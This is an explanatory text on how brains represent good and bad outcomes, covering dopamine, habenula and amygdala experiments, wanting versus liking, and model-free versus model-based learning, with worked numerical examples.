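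The neurons sorted less neatly by their response to the air puff itself, which inhibited 47 and excited only 11. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that it is useful for most dopamine neurons to help turn the animal's attention towards a picture before the animal has worked out whether it means something good or bad. The excited neurons' response to a picture did correlate with how quickly the monkeys looked at it. But if a neuron can respond differently to a warning and to the harm itself, "value neuron" and "salience neuron" are at best rough labels.

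A loud noise can also excite a neuron simply by being loud, so another approach is to change an outcome's value while keeping its physical properties the same. In *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters*, Hagihara and Lüthi (2024) gave hungry mice sugar water and condensed milk while recording from a small cluster of inhibitory neurons in the amygdala. About 42% of the 111 neurons responded. After the mice had eaten freely for a day, the same drinks produced much weaker responses, so the neurons' activity did not depend on taste alone. This result alone can't rule out salience, since food also becomes less interesting to a full mouse. But most of the neurons did not respond to foot shocks, which are highly salient, so positive valence is the better explanation.

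### Dopamine pauses and the lateral habenula

Pauses in dopamine firing are one way the brain could represent bad outcomes. These pauses can carry some information about degree, since inhibition in the 24 neurons that followed the value pattern was weaker when the air puff was less likely. But firing has less room to fall than to rise, because it cannot drop below zero. Kishida and Sands argue in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value* that a missed reward and a loss of any size would therefore produce the same pause, which seems too strong given the differences in inhibition.

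Many of these pauses may originate in the lateral habenula, a tiny structure near the middle of the brain. *Lateral habenula as a source of negative reward signals in dopamine neurons* (Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which monkeys looked at a target that appeared on the left or right. Looking at it earned juice on only one side, and the rewarded side switched without warning every 24 trials. In 43 of 49 habenula neurons, the response to the target depended on whether juice would follow. Most of these neurons fired more when the target meant no juice, less when it meant juice, or both. Dopamine neurons did the opposite, and both kinds of neuron reversed their responses soon after the rewarded side switched.

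When the target meant no juice, the habenula neurons responded before the dopamine neurons paused. To test whether the habenula could cause such a pause, the researchers gave it a single electrical pulse while recording from 22 dopamine neurons. The pulse inhibited 18 of them within a few hundredths of a second. Stimulating the thalamus, sometimes only a millimetre away, had no effect on the eight neurons they tested. When the target meant juice, however, the dopamine neurons responded first, so the habenula cannot have started their bursts. The experiment shows that the habenula can produce pauses in dopamine firing, but researchers would have to silence it to show that natural pauses depend on it.

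The habenula also responds to punishment. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Representation of negative motivational value in the primate lateral habenula*, used the juice and air-puff blocks again, but in both, the same blue square meant that nothing would happen. The square excited habenula neurons when it meant missing juice and inhibited them when it meant avoiding an air puff. The response changed within two or three trials of a new block.

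On average, the habenula neurons fired about as much for a missed drop of juice as for a guaranteed puff of air to the face. Their activity seems to reflect how bad an outcome is compared with the other possible outcomes in the current situation. An animal could not use this signal alone to decide which of the two it would rather avoid.

Researchers disagree about how the habenula gets this information. Li, Pullmann and Jhou (2019), in *Valence-encoding in the lateral habenula arises from the entopeduncular region*, found that valence signals in the rat habenula weakened when they temporarily inactivated a region centred on the entopeduncular nucleus, part of the basal ganglia. Lazaridis, Tzortzi and colleagues (2019), in *A hypothalamus-habenula circuit controls aversion*, attribute the negative signal to neurons in the lateral hypothalamus instead. The findings may be compatible, because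 the hypothalamus is next to the entopeduncular nucleus, and Li and colleagues allow that neighbouring tissue could have contributed to their result.

The human habenula is so small that ordinary brain scans can easily miss it. *BOLD responses to negative reward prediction errors in human habenula* (2010) introduced a way to locate it by its activity. The review *A Major Role for the Lateral Habenula in Depressive Illness* reports that the human habenula also responds to cues people have learned to associate with punishment.

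### Dopamine that responds to threat

In the tail of the striatum, at its back end, dopamine rises in response to threats. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, compared the tail with the lower striatum in mice. In the lower striatum, a new cue had no effect on dopamine activity until it had preceded a reward. In the tail, new cues produced a strong response immediately, as did rewarding, unpleasant and neutral stimuli.

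Dopamine in the tail of the striatum reinforces avoidance, even though its signal looks like salience. When researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail, mice still shied away from new or intense stimuli at first, but they did not keep avoiding them as normal mice do (*Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, 2018). Mice also avoided an option that came with light stimulation of these dopamine fibres, whereas such stimulation in the lower striatum usually acts as a reward.

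*Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a threat that never hurt the animals. Thirsty mice left a shelter to fetch water from an arena with a "monster" at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose sharply at the charge but did not respond to water, while dopamine in the neighbouring part of the striatum responded to water but not to the charge. Mice with larger dopamine responses to the monster gave up on the water more often.

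*Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit* (Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández et al., 2025) found that this signal behaves like a prediction error for harm. Male mice heard a tone and then received a foot shock. Over five pairings, the dopamine response to the shock shrank and the response to the tone grew, as happens when a cue predicts juice in the classic reward experiments. Unexpected shocks produced larger responses than expected ones. Mice without these dopamine neurons were worse at learning to fear the tone, but could still learn that a cue predicted a reward.

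In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rises when things are worse than expected, so a rise in dopamine means different things in different parts of the brain. This signal only partly matches a prediction error, because it did not fall when an expected shock did not come.

Experiments have not always found dopamine release in the tail of the striatum to be unpleasant. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that stimulating this release with light strengthened the link between a situation and an action, but had no detectable aversive effect, even at higher power. The same region did respond to threat in the same mice. The paper suggests that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat and action signals, in which case the effect of stimulation could depend on which group the light reaches.

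### How the amygdala assigns valence

A tone can come to mean food for one mouse and a shock for another, so learning must be able to link the same cue to either approach or avoidance. Much of this seems to happen in the basolateral amygdala, which receives sensory information and signals about reward and pain. In *A Circuit Mechanism for Differentiating Positive and Negative Associations*, Namburi, Beyeler and colleagues (2015) sorted neurons in this region by whether they send their fibres to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, or to the centromedial amygdala, which helps produce fear responses.

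After mice learned that a tone predicted a reward, synapses were stronger on the amygdala neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens and weaker on those that project to the centromedial amygdala. Fear learning had the opposite effect. Mice worked to receive light stimulation of the first group and acted to avoid stimulation of the second. When the researchers silenced the second group, the mice learned less about shocks and more about rewards. On this account, a cue gains positive or negative value when learning strengthens one of these pathways and weakens the other.

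Synapses change within a fraction of a second, but several seconds can separate a cue from its outcome, so the brain needs a way to link the two. In 2022, Hao Li and colleagues proposed that neurotensin, a small signalling protein, provides this link. Neurons in the thalamus release it into the basolateral amygdala, where its level rose after reward learning and fell after punishment learning. Stimulating these neurons helped mice learn about rewards, while removing the neurotensin gene from these neurons made the mice learn more about punishments. Neurotensin appears to shift the amygdala towards assigning positive valence, and it acts for long enough to link events that are seconds apart.

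The positive and negative neurons also inhibit each other. *Antagonistic negative and positive neurons of the basolateral amygdala* (Kim, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016) identified two genetically distinct populations in mice that do this. Hagihara and Lüthi found a similar arrangement among the inhibitory neurons nearby. One cluster is the one that responded to sugar and milk. In the other, about 79% of neurons responded to a moderate shock, and almost none increased their firing to food. Stronger shocks produced larger responses. Because each cluster inhibits the other, activity in one should weaken the opposite reaction.

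The sorting by destination is only approximate, because many basolateral neurons respond to both good and bad events. In *Basolateral amygdala neurons await oscillatory recruitment into valence-relevant ensembles*, Amaya, He and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines which neurons become active on a given occasion. Earlier studies had linked slow rhythms in the amygdala, at about 2 to 6 cycles a second, to fear, and slightly faster ones, at 7 to 12, to safety. Using light to drive inhibitory neurons, the researchers imposed a rhythm of 4 or 8 cycles a second on the amygdala and recorded 275 cells in six mice. The slower rhythm preferentially activated 35 cells and the faster one 72, while 70 responded to both. The mice had not yet learned anything in the experiment, so these differences existed beforehand.

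Amaya and colleagues then labelled the neurons that were active when other mice learned to fear a place, or later learned that it was safe. The slower rhythm tended to reactivate the fear neurons and the faster one the safety neurons. If natural rhythms do the same, the amygdala's current rhythm could influence whether an event activates fear or safety neurons. But the team did not show that either rhythm gave a new cue the corresponding valence. Learning that a place is now safe is also different from learning that it is good.

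### Dopamine and serotonin

Levels of serotonin, a chemical that neurons at the base of the brain release widely, often move in the opposite direction to dopamine levels. Kishida and Sands describe recordings that showed this in the human striatum during the investment game. Researchers have since used the same kind of recording to measure the release of both chemicals while people read emotional words.

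The best evidence that this opposition affects learning comes from mice. In 2024, Daniel Cardozo Pinto and colleagues found that rewards raised dopamine and lowered serotonin in the nucleus accumbens. Blocking either change alone had a modest effect on how well the mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, but blocking both severely disrupted this learning. Producing both changes artificially was also more rewarding than producing either alone. A fall in serotonin therefore seems to be part of the teaching signal.

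Serotonin seems to affect when some brain regions distinguish good from bad, as well as which way they respond, so it does not simply stand for "bad". Lim and Ogundele (2026), in *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo-striaterminalis circuits*, exposed anaesthetised male mice to a pleasant smell (female urine), an unpleasant one (a chemical that mice avoid) and plain saline. They increased or reduced serotonin signalling in the central amygdala, and recorded neural activity there and in a connected region. More serotonin made the responses to the three smells easier to tell apart, but only after the smell had gone. Less serotonin did so both during the smell and afterwards. With only one pleasant and one unpleasant smell, though, the neurons could have been distinguishing the smells themselves rather than whether they were good or bad, and anaesthetised mice cannot show what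 they would approach.

### A model with separate primary and learned value

*A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer model of how many of these regions could work together. The model has two learning systems. The learned-value system, centred on the amygdala, learns which cues come before rewards and triggers a dopamine burst when such a cue appears. The primary-value system, centred on the lower striatum, learns when a primary reward is due.

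Suppose a tone comes before juice. At first, the juice triggers a burst of firing in the dopamine neurons. With training, the amygdala part of the model learns to trigger a burst at the tone, while the striatal part learns to inhibit the dopamine neurons when the juice is due, which cancels the burst to the juice. If the juice does not come, the striatal part activates the habenula, and the dopamine neurons pause.

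In simple temporal-difference learning, the dopamine burst to the tone grows as the burst to the juice shrinks, because both depend on the same set of value estimates. In Mollick and colleagues' model, the two changes can happen separately, and some recordings support this. When the reward comes more than about four seconds after the cue, dopamine neurons learn to respond to the cue but still respond almost fully to the reward, even after long training.

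Each system also has opposing pathways that collect evidence for and against a particular outcome. When juice stops following the tone, the model keeps the association it learned and adds an exception. Animals seem to do something similar. After a learned response disappears, a single unexpected reward can restore most of it, and relearning is faster than the original learning. A value may therefore persist after it stops affecting behaviour.

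The model has separate pathways for good and bad outcomes, and they work differently. Dopamine neurons stop responding to a fully expected reward, but those that pause for punishment still pause somewhat when the punishment is predictable. Mollick and colleagues point out that this makes sense because an expected danger is still worth avoiding. The model also keeps different kinds of reward separate until the last step, where they combine into a single dopamine signal. This helps address the concern that an animal guided by one number would approach food when it is thirsty.

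All this makes the model much more complicated than the temporal-difference equation, and it was built with many of these findings in mind. Its ability to reproduce them is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Its main contribution is to show that one dopamine signal could come from several systems, each with its own record of what is good or bad.

### Wanting and liking

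The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull that makes an animal approach something and work for it, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. He uses quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. To measure "liking" in rats, he and his colleagues film the rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

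Berridge concludes that dopamine produces wanting and that other chemicals produce liking. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips, a sign of pleasure, when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more pleasure. Opioids in small areas of the nucleus accumbens and nearby regions do increase pleasure reactions.

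If wanting depended only on stored value, it could change only after new experience. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge tested this with salt:

1. They taught rats that one metal lever, when it slid out of the wall, meant that sugar water was about to flow into their mouths. A different lever meant an intensely salty solution.
2. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, since the solution was much saltier than seawater and they found it disgusting.
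3. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of sodium, a condition these rats had never experienced.
4. They presented the levers again without delivering any salt, so the rats could not discover that it now tasted good.
5. The rats immediately went to the salt lever and gnawed it, about as eagerly as the sugar lever.

The rats' experiences with the salt lever had all been bad, so a value learned from them would have been negative, and strengthening that value would only have made it more negative. The rats' brains must have combined what the lever predicted with what their bodies now needed.

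This is strong evidence that stored value does not always determine what an animal wants. The rats still had to learn that the lever signaled salt, so the result does not refute the idea that animals learn from prediction errors. It is also a special case, because rats have an innate appetite for sodium when they lack it, and no comparable bodily need could suddenly make someone want freedom or honesty.

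The claim that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure is less certain for people. In a 2019 study by Laura Ferreri and colleagues, volunteers enjoyed music more after taking L-dopa and less after taking a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Dopamine may matter more for pleasures that depend on anticipation, as the pleasure of music often does, than for the taste of sugar.

### Happiness and prediction errors

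How happy people say they are depends partly on whether things have recently gone better than expected. Robb Rutledge and colleagues showed this in 2014 by asking 26 people in a scanner to choose between certain amounts of money and gambles. The odds were always visible, so there was nothing to learn. Every few choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. This equation described the ratings well:

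Happiness = w₀ + w₁(certain rewards) + w₂(expected values of gambles) + w₃(prediction errors)

Each bracket is a sum over recent trials, with older trials counting less, and the weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each influence matters. Suppose w₂ is 0.5 and w₃ is 1. Winning $10 on a gamble with a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of nothing adds 0.5 × 5 for the expected value and 5 for the prediction error, or 7.5. If the chance of winning was 90%, the same $10 adds 0.5 × 9 + 1, or 5.5. The equation also predicted the ratings of more than 18,000 people who played a similar game on their phones.

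Social expectations have a similar effect. Kishida and Sands describe a 2013 experiment by Xiang and colleagues in which people received a series of offers to split some money. How people felt about an offer depended on the offers they were used to, so a split that pleased people used to low offers could disappoint those used to high ones.

Rutledge's result connects a signal usually attributed to dopamine with a good feeling. This need not contradict Berridge's result, because the two measured different things. Rutledge asked people about their mood, whereas Berridge's measures concern the pleasure of a particular taste. A favourite meal can taste as good as ever without improving someone's mood, because they expected it to taste that good. Rutledge also measured blood flow in the striatum, which does not show that dopamine was responsible. His group found more direct evidence of dopamine's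 role in a 2015 follow-up, in which L-dopa increased the happiness people got from some rewards. Kishida and Sands point out that the researchers who recorded fast dopamine changes in the human striatum during the investment game did not ask the players how they felt.

Mood can also distort what people learn. In an experiment by Eran Eldar and Yael Niv, people played slot machines before and after a wheel of fortune gave them a large win or loss. The change in mood affected how they evaluated the smaller outcomes that followed, particularly if they were prone to mood swings. People could therefore overvalue something they first encounter on a very good day.

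### One scale for different goods

People can choose between a sandwich and a concert ticket, so the brain must have some way to compare them. In 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people while they made real choices about food, other goods and gambles for money. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) rose with the value people placed on items of all three kinds.

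A brain area could respond to the value of several kinds of goods but represent it differently for each. Daniel McNamee and colleagues tested this in 2013 by examining fine-grained patterns of brain activity. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the pattern associated with high value was the same for different kinds of goods. Slightly lower down, food and consumer goods had separate patterns. The brain may therefore represent how good something is as food before it represents how good it is overall.

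Oscar Bartra and colleagues combined 206 brain-scanning studies in a 2013 analysis. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and parts of the striatum, activity rose with subjective value, both for money and for primary rewards such as food. Other regions, including the anterior insula, became more active for both very good and very bad outcomes, as expected if they track salience.

There is some evidence that the vmPFC is needed for consistent choices. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2007 that patients with vmPFC damage were more likely than others to prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, even in simple choices between familiar things. The patients could still say what they preferred, so the vmPFC cannot be the only place where the brain represents value.

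Whether the brain represents bad things on the same scale as good ones depends on the kind of bad thing. When Sabrina Tom and colleagues offered people gambles in 2007, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and striatum rose with the amount they could win and fell with the amount they could lose, so possible losses of money did not seem to require a separate system. But at least in animals, the tail of the striatum and parts of the amygdala respond much more to pain and physical threat than to reward.

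An animal can also act on a reward while still responding to a threat. Over several sessions, the mice that met the monster became better at collecting water. But on successful trips, they still ran back to the shelter faster than when there was no monster.

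## Stored values and values worked out from a model

Someone deciding whether to go to a demonstration might rely on how much she enjoyed earlier ones, or she might think through what will probably happen at this one. Either method gives a value that her brain can compare with the value of staying at home. But if the forecast changes to heavy rain, only the second method will lower the demonstration's value before she goes.

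Relying on past reward is called model-free learning, and working out the consequences is called model-based learning. The "model" is the learner's knowledge of what leads to what.

### What each learner stores

A model-free learner stores a number for each action it can take in a situation. This number, Q(a), is a cached value. When action *a* leads directly to a reward r, the learner updates it with the familiar prediction error:

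Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

If the reward comes several steps later, temporal-difference learning passes its value back to the earlier steps. The learner keeps this value but no record of what the reward was or how the action produced it, so it can look the value up almost instantly but cannot revise it by reasoning.

A model-based learner stores the probability that each action leads to each state, P(s|a), and how good each state is, V(s). It computes the value of an action when it needs it:

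Q(a) = Σ P(s|a)V(s)

Suppose the woman thinks the demonstration has an 80% chance of leading to a good evening with friends, worth 5, and a 20% chance of leaving her soaked and cold, worth −3. The demonstration's value is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3), or 3.4. If the new forecast raises the chance of a soaking to 70%, the value falls to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−3), or −0.6, and she stays at home. The forecast would not change her cached value, which was built up at dry demonstrations and would change only after she had stood in the rain at one.

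The model can include links between events that have never come with a reward, as in sensory preconditioning, where an animal learns that one neutral cue follows another. But computing values from it takes time and effort. With two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences. A real planner has to stop looking ahead at some point, and it might then use a cached value for the steps beyond that point.

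### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists disagreed about what animals learn from reward long before anyone wrote equations for it. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens the link between a situation and an action. Edward Tolman thought that animals also learn which outcome an action produces. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that the two theories make different predictions when the outcome loses its value or the action stops producing it. Only an animal that has learned which outcome its action produces should adjust straight away.

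In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The experimenter withholds the food because even a model-free learner would soon learn to stop pressing if it got unpleasant food. A rat that presses less from the start must have combined its knowledge that the lever produces this food with its new dislike of the food.

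*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a version of this test that controls for how full the animals are. Mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they had 45 minutes with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been working for than after filling up on the other one.

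Longer training can remove this sensitivity. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes Christopher Adams's finding that moderately trained animals responded less after devaluation, whereas heavily trained ones kept responding as before. Psychologists call the persistent behaviour a habit and the flexible behaviour goal-directed. The effect of long training is much harder to produce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts.

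Damage to different parts of a rat's brain affects goal-directed and habitual behaviour separately. Drummond and Niv discuss lesions of the prelimbic cortex, in the frontal lobe, and the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum. Rats without a working prelimbic cortex keep pressing for devalued food even after little training, while rats without a working dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after a lot of training. Goal-directed behaviour also depends on the dorsomedial striatum, which is next to the dorsolateral part that supports habits.

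### Choosing between the two

If the brain has both methods, it needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain uses whichever is likely to be more accurate at the time. In their model, each method also produces an estimate of how uncertain its values are, and the less uncertain method controls behaviour.

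A model-based learner makes better use of a few experiences than a model-free learner, because one new fact can change the value of every action that depends on it. A model-free learner needs many repetitions before its values are reliable, so the model should control behavior early in training. With practice, the cached values improve, while planning remains prone to errors that build up over a long chain of steps. Control then passes to the cached values, which would explain why heavily trained rats ignore devaluation.

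*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* offers a different reason for the shift. Planning takes time in which the animal could be earning rewards, so it is worth doing only when the extra accuracy is likely to improve the choice. For a heavily trained rat that has found one action far better than the rest, more planning is unlikely to change its choice. Some evidence suggests that people adjust in a similar way. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports that how much people rely on a model depends on the demands of the environment.

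If these accounts extend to ideas, people should judge an unfamiliar proposal mostly by its expected consequences and a slogan they have heard for decades mostly by its stored value. This prediction is an extrapolation from lever-pressing experiments, and ideas differ from levers because people can keep learning new facts about an idea for years.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one test per animal, which makes it hard to study a mixture of both methods. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that in effect repeats the test on every trial. Seventeen people each made 201 pairs of choices in a scanner. They first chose between two symbols. One led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other had the opposite odds. On the coloured screen they chose between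 two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

The informative trials are those where an unusual transition ends in a reward. In this example, the first symbols are A and B, and A usually leads to pink and B to blue. Every value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. A player chooses A, makes the unusual transition to blue, picks a symbol there and wins 1.

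A model-free learner that gives full credit to the first choice raises Q(A) to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.75. Nothing happened after B, so Q(B) stays at 0.5. This learner will tend to choose A again.

A model-based learner concludes that blue is a better place to be. The value of blue, which is the value of the best symbol there, rises to 0.75, and pink stays at 0.5. The action values are then:

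Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

Both values have gone up, but B's has gone up more, even though the player didn't choose B, because B leads to blue more reliably. This learner will tend to switch to B.

Daw and colleagues allowed for people who do some of each by using a weighted mixture:

Q(a) = w × Q_model-based(a) + (1 − w) × Q_model-free(a)

When they fitted this to each person's choices, the median w was 0.39. In the example, that gives:

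| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model-based | 0.575 | 0.675 |
| Mixture, w = 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The typical player would therefore still lean towards A, but less than after a win that followed the usual transition. With these numbers, the player would favour B only if w exceeded about 0.71.

The choices showed both patterns. People generally repeated a first choice that had led to a win, but less often when the transition had been rare. People varied a good deal, with the effect of reward reliable in 14 of the 17 and the effect of the transition reliable in 10.

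Daw and colleagues found that the prediction error signal in the lower striatum, measured through blood flow, reflected model-based values as well as model-free ones. The model-based part was stronger in people whose choices were more model-based. They had expected the signal to be purely model-free, as the standard account of dopamine implied, and they acknowledge that the model-based part might come from a source other than dopamine.

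A model might help to train cached values. The critic, the part of the system that estimates value, could use the model to work out how good a situation is, and the resulting errors could then strengthen actions that the brain later repeats without planning. Some algorithms, such as Dyna, also learn from simulated events, updating cached values as though the events had happened. If brains do something similar, an idea could acquire a cached value when someone thinks about its consequences, even if none of them occur.

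### Misunderstood instructions

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that a person who plans with a wrong model of the task can look partly model-free. The mixture in the two-step task therefore might not come from two ways of learning.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task* describes how they came to this by accident while studying habits with a similar task. Rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither method predicts. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes. The player travels by magic carpet in one version and by spaceship in another, and the story gives a reason for arriving at the wrong place.

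*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task*, a poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), reports the early results. The median w was 0.76 with the magic carpet and 0.79 with the spaceship, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. The common and rare transitions had the same probabilities as in the original task.

They also simulated players who always planned but held a false belief. One kind believed that choosing a particular first symbol halved the chance of winning afterwards. Another learned much more from a result after a common transition than after a rare one. The standard analysis wrongly classified both as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning.

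This shows that the usual evidence for model-free learning in the task is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that people never use cached values. In a later replication, 59 people received the magic carpet instructions, and their choices again showed a mixture, even after excluding anyone who had answered a question about the task wrongly. Reward had a larger direct effect on choices when the symbols stayed in fixed positions, so that the same choice always needed the same key press. This is expected if the model-free part involves links between a sight and a movement.

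People also rarely discover the right model without help. Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems* describes an experiment in which only a small minority of about 200 people became model-based through experience alone, despite long practice. Much of what a person works out about a task or an abstract idea may therefore depend on how it was explained to her.

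The two-step task may also be a poor measure of habit and of planning. In 2015, Claire Gillan and colleagues found that the degree to which people's choices were model-free did not predict whether they kept responding for a devalued outcome. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) found that a board game detected a planning problem in patients with vmPFC damage that the two-step task missed. The 30 patients did no worse on the two-step task than 19 patients with damage elsewhere or 20 healthy people, mainly because nobody in any group planned much.

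The board game was Four-in-a-Row, on a grid of four by nine squares. Ten patients with vmPFC damage each played 40 games against computer opponents of varying strength, and did worse than both comparison groups. A model of their moves suggested that they looked fewer moves ahead and more often overlooked important features of the board, such as three pieces in a row. The group was small, and three of the ten also had damage in other relevant areas. Still, the results suggest that the vmPFC helps work out values as well as compare them, at least when the consequences are several steps away.

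### Dopamine drugs and planning

Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012) found that raising dopamine made people more model-based, in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*. Some researchers had expected it to make people more model-free, because dopamine is associated with cached values. Eighteen healthy men did the two-step task once on L-dopa and once on a placebo. Fourteen of them gave model-based values more weight on L-dopa, and the drug had no detectable effect on how fast they learned. Most of the difference between L-dopa and placebo appeared after trials without a reward.

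Studies of Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, fit this result. According to *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, patients off their medication planned less than healthy people in the two-step task, and medication removed the difference. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that patients with more severe disease did worse on a devaluation test.

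Later experiments in healthy people have given less clear results. *L-DOPA reduces model-free control of behavior* (2019) also used the two-step task. L-dopa weakened the direct effect of reward on choice, but it increased planning only in people with high working memory capacity. It did not change prediction error signals in the brain.

In *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, Deserno, Moran and colleagues tested 62 people on a different task and found that L-dopa changed neither model-based nor model-free choice, but did change how the two worked together. Players chose vehicles, each of which visited two destinations where they could win money. On some trials they chose a pair of vehicles, and an unseen ghost picked one of the two. Both vehicles visited the first destination, so players who knew the routes could only tell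 which one the ghost had picked from the second. On L-dopa, players gave that vehicle more of the credit for a win at the second destination. Dopamine may therefore help people use a model to credit the right cause, which matters for ideas because people often have to infer the cause of a good outcome.

In *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025) used a similar task without the ghost. L-dopa again did not increase model-based choice in their 30 participants, though it did strengthen the link between confidence on one trial and planning on the next. Neither null result directly contradicts the finding by Wunderlich's group, because the task was different. But that group tested 18 men, and the closest later experiment found the effect only in some participants, so the evidence that extra dopamine makes healthy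 people plan more is weak.

### Storing predictions of future states

A learner can also store something between a finished value and a full model. In a successor representation, it stores how often it expects to visit each later state, with distant visits counting for less. Call this number M(s, s′) for a learner now in state s and a later state s′. The value of s is then:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

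R(s′) is the reward in each later state. The learner can acquire M through temporal-difference learning, by predicting future visits to each state in the same way it would predict future rewards. It doesn't need to search through sequences of steps, because M already summarises where they lead.

If we ignore discounting, the woman in the demonstration example would have stored 0.8 for an evening with friends and 0.2 for a soaking. If a quarrel with her friends reduces the value of an evening with them to 1, the value of going drops immediately from 3.4 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3), or 0.2. But if the forecast changes instead, her stored 0.8 and 0.2 are out of date, and the value of going stays at 3.4 until experience corrects them. A model-based learner would adjust to both changes immediately, and a model-free learner to neither.

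In two experiments, people showed part of this pattern. They adjusted their choices better when the rewards at the end of a sequence had changed than when the sequence itself had. They still adjusted somewhat to a changed sequence, so they can't have been relying on a successor representation alone. Successor representations also make devaluation experiments harder to interpret, because an animal that stops working for devalued food may have a stored prediction of the food but no ability to plan.

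### When a reward is information

Reward can change behaviour without changing any stored value. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, compare this with weekdays and weekends. People behave differently on Saturday because they know what day it is, without having to relearn the value of going to work.

Researchers trained 18 mice on a version of the two-step task. A mouse poked a left or right port, which led to one of two reward ports, up or down, 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. In some blocks, the upper port gave a reward 80% of the time and the lower one 20%. In others, these odds were reversed, and in neutral blocks both ports gave a reward half the time. A reward at the upper port was therefore evidence that the lower port was currently bad. A mouse that understood this could keep track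 of a single hidden fact, which reward port was good, and make a fixed choice in each case.

The mice's choices fitted this strategy, but they fitted a modified version of model-based learning equally well. Dopamine responses helped to distinguish the two. If a mouse learns the value of each port separately, a reward at the upper port should not change the value it assigns to the lower one. But the dopamine response to reaching the lower port was smaller when the previous trial had ended in a reward at the upper port, so the prediction errors reflected what the mouse had inferred about a port it had not just visited.

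The researchers then used light to stimulate or inhibit dopamine neurons at the moment the mouse learned whether it had won. This had no effect on its later choices, although real rewards affected them strongly. The researchers reproduced both results with an artificial neural network. One part of the network, representing the cortex, learned to predict what would happen next, and another, representing the striatum and its connected regions, used prediction errors to learn what to do in each hidden state. Once the network had learned the task, a reward changed its choices by providing information about which hidden state it was in.

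This result does not contradict the earlier experiments in which dopamine stimulation caused learning. These mice were highly trained, and they may have needed dopamine while they were still learning what to do in each state. But the result does mean that a rapid change of preference is poor evidence that a value has changed. Suppose the woman with the leaflet finds out that a tobacco company paid for the "freedom" campaign. She may throw the leaflet away without liking freedom any less, because she now represents the situation as advertising.

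### Repetition without value

A habit might not involve value at all. In a model-free learner, even a habitual action has a stored value, which could be out of date. But an animal might simply become more likely to do whatever it has usually done in a situation. The learning signal would then be an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. If H is the strength of the link between a situation and an action, each repetition changes it by

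ΔH = α(1 − H)

This equation has no reward term, so an action that the animal takes every time becomes fully predicted, whether or not it leads to a reward.

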